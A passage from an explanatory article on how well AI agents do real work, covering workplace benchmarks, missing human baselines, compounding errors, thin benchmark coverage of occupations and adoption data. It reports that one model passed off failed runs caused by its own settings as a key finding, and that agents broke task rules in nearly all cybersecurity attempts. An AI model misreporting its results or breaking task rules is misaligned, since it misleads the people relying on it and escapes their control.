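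Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean the models could do 65 percent of the work. If a task had ten rubric items and a model had an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one, the model would meet 65 percent of the items on average but all ten on only about 1.3 percent of tasks.

The missing items may also be harder than the ones the models already meet, so a straight line from 65 to 100 percent could give too early a date for automation. Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

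The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing a solved task lowers the average score, just as retiring a solved benchmark does.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a second report, from 17 November 2026, on six models. None met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One strength of the test is that Epoch AI knows exactly what it expects from this work, but other employers may have different standards and easier or harder tasks.

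### Berkeley's exam and GDPx

The Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at UC Berkeley led a much broader test, *Agents' Last Exam*. In the paper, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's high benchmark scores have brought little economic benefit in many professions largely because benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on real work. According to a summary by the education site DAIR.AI Academy, more than 250 industry experts helped build over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work. Each task has an outcome that graders can check objectively.

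Leading agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. On the hardest tier, frontier models averaged less than 1 percent, according to *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026) by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. The overall score therefore depends on what share of the tasks are hard. For example, an agent that completes 50 percent of the easier tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones would score about 25 percent if half the tasks were hard, but about 40 percent if only a fifth were.

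Sun told a reporter that the team built the exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. One score from mid-2026 gives forecasters a starting point for a trend, but it can't refute a prediction about 2027.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published GDPx on 2 November 2026. According to Under30CEO, the firm objects that GDPval gives the model every detail it needs. GDPx instead puts agents in simulated workplaces, with a default limit of eight hours per task. In one finance task, where a fund buys about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million, the agent has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files.

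Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives the leading results.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

These scores are averages over 11 equally weighted fields, with three attempts at each task, according to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 must therefore have averaged about 14.7 percent in the other nine fields. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, Astra ranks first.

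Another benchmark gives very different results for finance and law. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* lists a score of 84.2 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon on APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The same model scored zero in law on GDPx. A forecast of when AI will match lawyers would therefore depend heavily on the benchmark used, and GDPx has no trend in law to extrapolate yet because every model scores zero.

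GDPx also tests whether agents follow rules. They broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. An employer would probably not accept that from a person, even if the work was otherwise good.

### Do people do better?

A low AI score can show that a task is hard without showing that people are better at it. The next table compares the evidence on human performance for the three tests.

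| Test | Best AI result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 65% of rubric items | A standard for employees, but no average employee score in the published summary |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | About one task in four | None in PYMNTS's report |
| GDPx | 12% | None in the reports by Tamindir, Under30CEO or Menow |

Professionals can score far below 100 percent on their own kind of work. The 12 accountants in Barton's study averaged about 37 percent, even on simplified tasks. An agent that completed one in four tasks on the Berkeley exam would be close to parity if professionals scored 30 percent, but far behind if they scored 90 percent. GDPx scores also need a human baseline, since a lawyer who had never seen the files might also fail a task with an eight-hour limit.

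The people who supply the tasks may also benefit from low scores. Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks for GDPx, and a test that models fail can help them sell more data. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time. This screening gives some protection against faulty tasks, but it doesn't show how people would score.

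High scores can also mislead. Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared models' scores on them with their scores on OpenAI's public tasks. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 85.6 percent on the public tasks to 62.9 percent on the new ones, and Claude Fable 5's fell from 78.6 to 65.3 percent. Of the five models listed, Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks and highest on the new ones. Developers may have trained their models on work that resembles the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. Giving both sets to professionals would help distinguish these explanations, because harder tasks should lower their scores too.

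### Ten steps at 95 percent

Long projects are difficult partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a report takes ten steps, each step depends on the one before it, and an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole report is right is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

An agent that gets 95 percent of single steps right would therefore fail four reports out of ten. The same arithmetic applies to people, who also make mistakes in 5 percent of steps on some kinds of work. But people often notice and fix their mistakes before they move on, and an agent can do this too.

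In the next table, the agent can check each step and retry once when it finds a mistake. The retry also succeeds 95 percent of the time.

| Share of mistakes the check finds | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80 percent | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

The simple arithmetic therefore doesn't hold when an agent can check its work and retry, provided that the check finds the mistakes and the second attempt can succeed. Both conditions are often met in programming, where an agent can run the code and see an error message. They are less likely to be met when the agent has misunderstood the request, because it will probably misunderstand it again. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch AI failed in this way. The model detected that many runs had returned no answer but treated this as a result, so nothing prompted it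 to start again.

The 60 percent figure is also too low if mistakes tend to occur together. If an agent gets all ten steps right on 95 percent of reports and all ten wrong on the rest, its success rate is 95 percent both for each step and for whole reports. A forecaster should therefore measure success on complete projects instead of multiplying scores from short tasks.

Rare errors are hard to measure. Suppose a model completes all 240 RLI projects without a mistake, and the projects are a random sample of its future work. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An employee with that failure rate who does 20 tasks a week would make about one mistake a month. That might be acceptable in draft advertisements but not in drug doses or payments to suppliers. A tester would need about 300 consecutive successes to show, at the same confidence level,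 that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Even if AI reliably automates most of a job's tasks, the job may remain. In a hypothetical team, ten analysts each work 40 hours a week. AI takes over some of their tasks, but a person still has to review its work, which takes 20 percent of the time those tasks used to take.

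| Share of hours AI takes over | Human hours left per analyst | People needed for the same work | People needed for twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 70% | 17.6 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

When AI handles 70 percent of the hours, each analyst still has 12 hours of other work, such as meeting clients and deciding what to analyse, plus 5.6 hours of review. The firm needs fewer than half as many analysts if demand stays the same. If cheaper analysis leads clients to order twice as much, it needs almost as many as before. If AI handles only 50 percent of the hours and demand doubles, the firm needs more analysts than before.

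If demand doesn't grow, five of the ten people in the example might lose their jobs even though the occupation survives. Predicting how many people will have work therefore requires more than a forecast of how many tasks AI can do. It also requires estimates of the remaining hours of work, the time needed for review and the growth in demand.

### Most occupations have few tests

Claims about "the average worker" need evidence from many occupations, but benchmarks cover only some of them. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks with the occupations and tasks in the O*NET database. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark questions or assignments, and six of the 22 job families have no such occupation. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent.

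| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |

A forecaster who extends scores from programming and finance to the average worker is extrapolating twice, from today's models to later ones and from occupations with tests to occupations without them. Only the first extrapolation is based on a trend line. Without tests for nurses or teachers, the forecaster has little evidence either way about how well AI does their work. Most forecasts would be more accurate if they named the occupations that the benchmark covers.

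The map gives a small occupation the same weight as a large one, so the number of occupations also isn't a share of workers or wages. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, US employers pay computer and mathematical workers $563.6 billion a year and managers $1,326.3 billion. Computer and mathematical workers, the best-covered job family in the table, therefore earn less than half as much in total as managers, whose work has much weaker coverage.

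The same article describes a separate study that found wider coverage, with GDPval alone covering 47.8 percent of work activities and all the study's benchmarks together covering 56.5 percent. Work activities are broader than O*NET's tasks, so a single assignment can count towards many jobs. Mercor also limits its map to public agent benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Both studies found large gaps, but the reported coverage could be 5 percent of tasks or 57 percent of activities, depending on which study is cited.

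Mercor sells data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits if they see a mostly empty map and conclude that they need more benchmarks. The counts may still be right, but how empty the map looks depends on the five-item threshold and on which benchmarks were included.

### What has happened in workplaces

Barton describes a "trillion-dollar paradox" in which benchmark scores have risen sharply but AI has contributed little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI work that meets 65 percent of an employer's requirements saves little time, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. If they are right, the economic effect should grow as AI does more tasks well enough that nobody has to correct its work.

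Software offers a more direct comparison of activity and output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The numbers make sense if coding is only part of the work behind a release. If coding makes up 36 percent of that work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases rise by about 30 percent. This calculation is only an illustration, because more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Judging by the downloads, the extra releases may also have been worth little to users.

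The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published in August 2026. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. The figure doesn't measure how much work AI does, so a firm that uses it to edit emails may count the same as one that has automated its accounts.

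The evidence on young graduates is harder to interpret. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. AI could have caused the gap by doing work that firms used to give to beginners. Higher interest rates or a correction after technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic could also have reduced hiring in some of the same jobs. Even if AI is the cause, firms may have stopped hiring because they expect it to improve, in which case the gap would be weak evidence that AI already matches a graduate.

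Slow adoption neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of what AI can do. Firms may hold back because AI can't do the work, but also because they haven't connected it to their files, don't trust it, or would have to reorganise several departments first. Fast adoption doesn't settle the question either, since firms can buy tools that turn out not to work. Better evidence would come from firms that already use AI for a particular kind of work. They could record how often they accept its results without changes, and how often their employees' work passes the same review. A forecaster could then fit a trend to the AI's acceptance rate and use the employees' rate as the human baseline.
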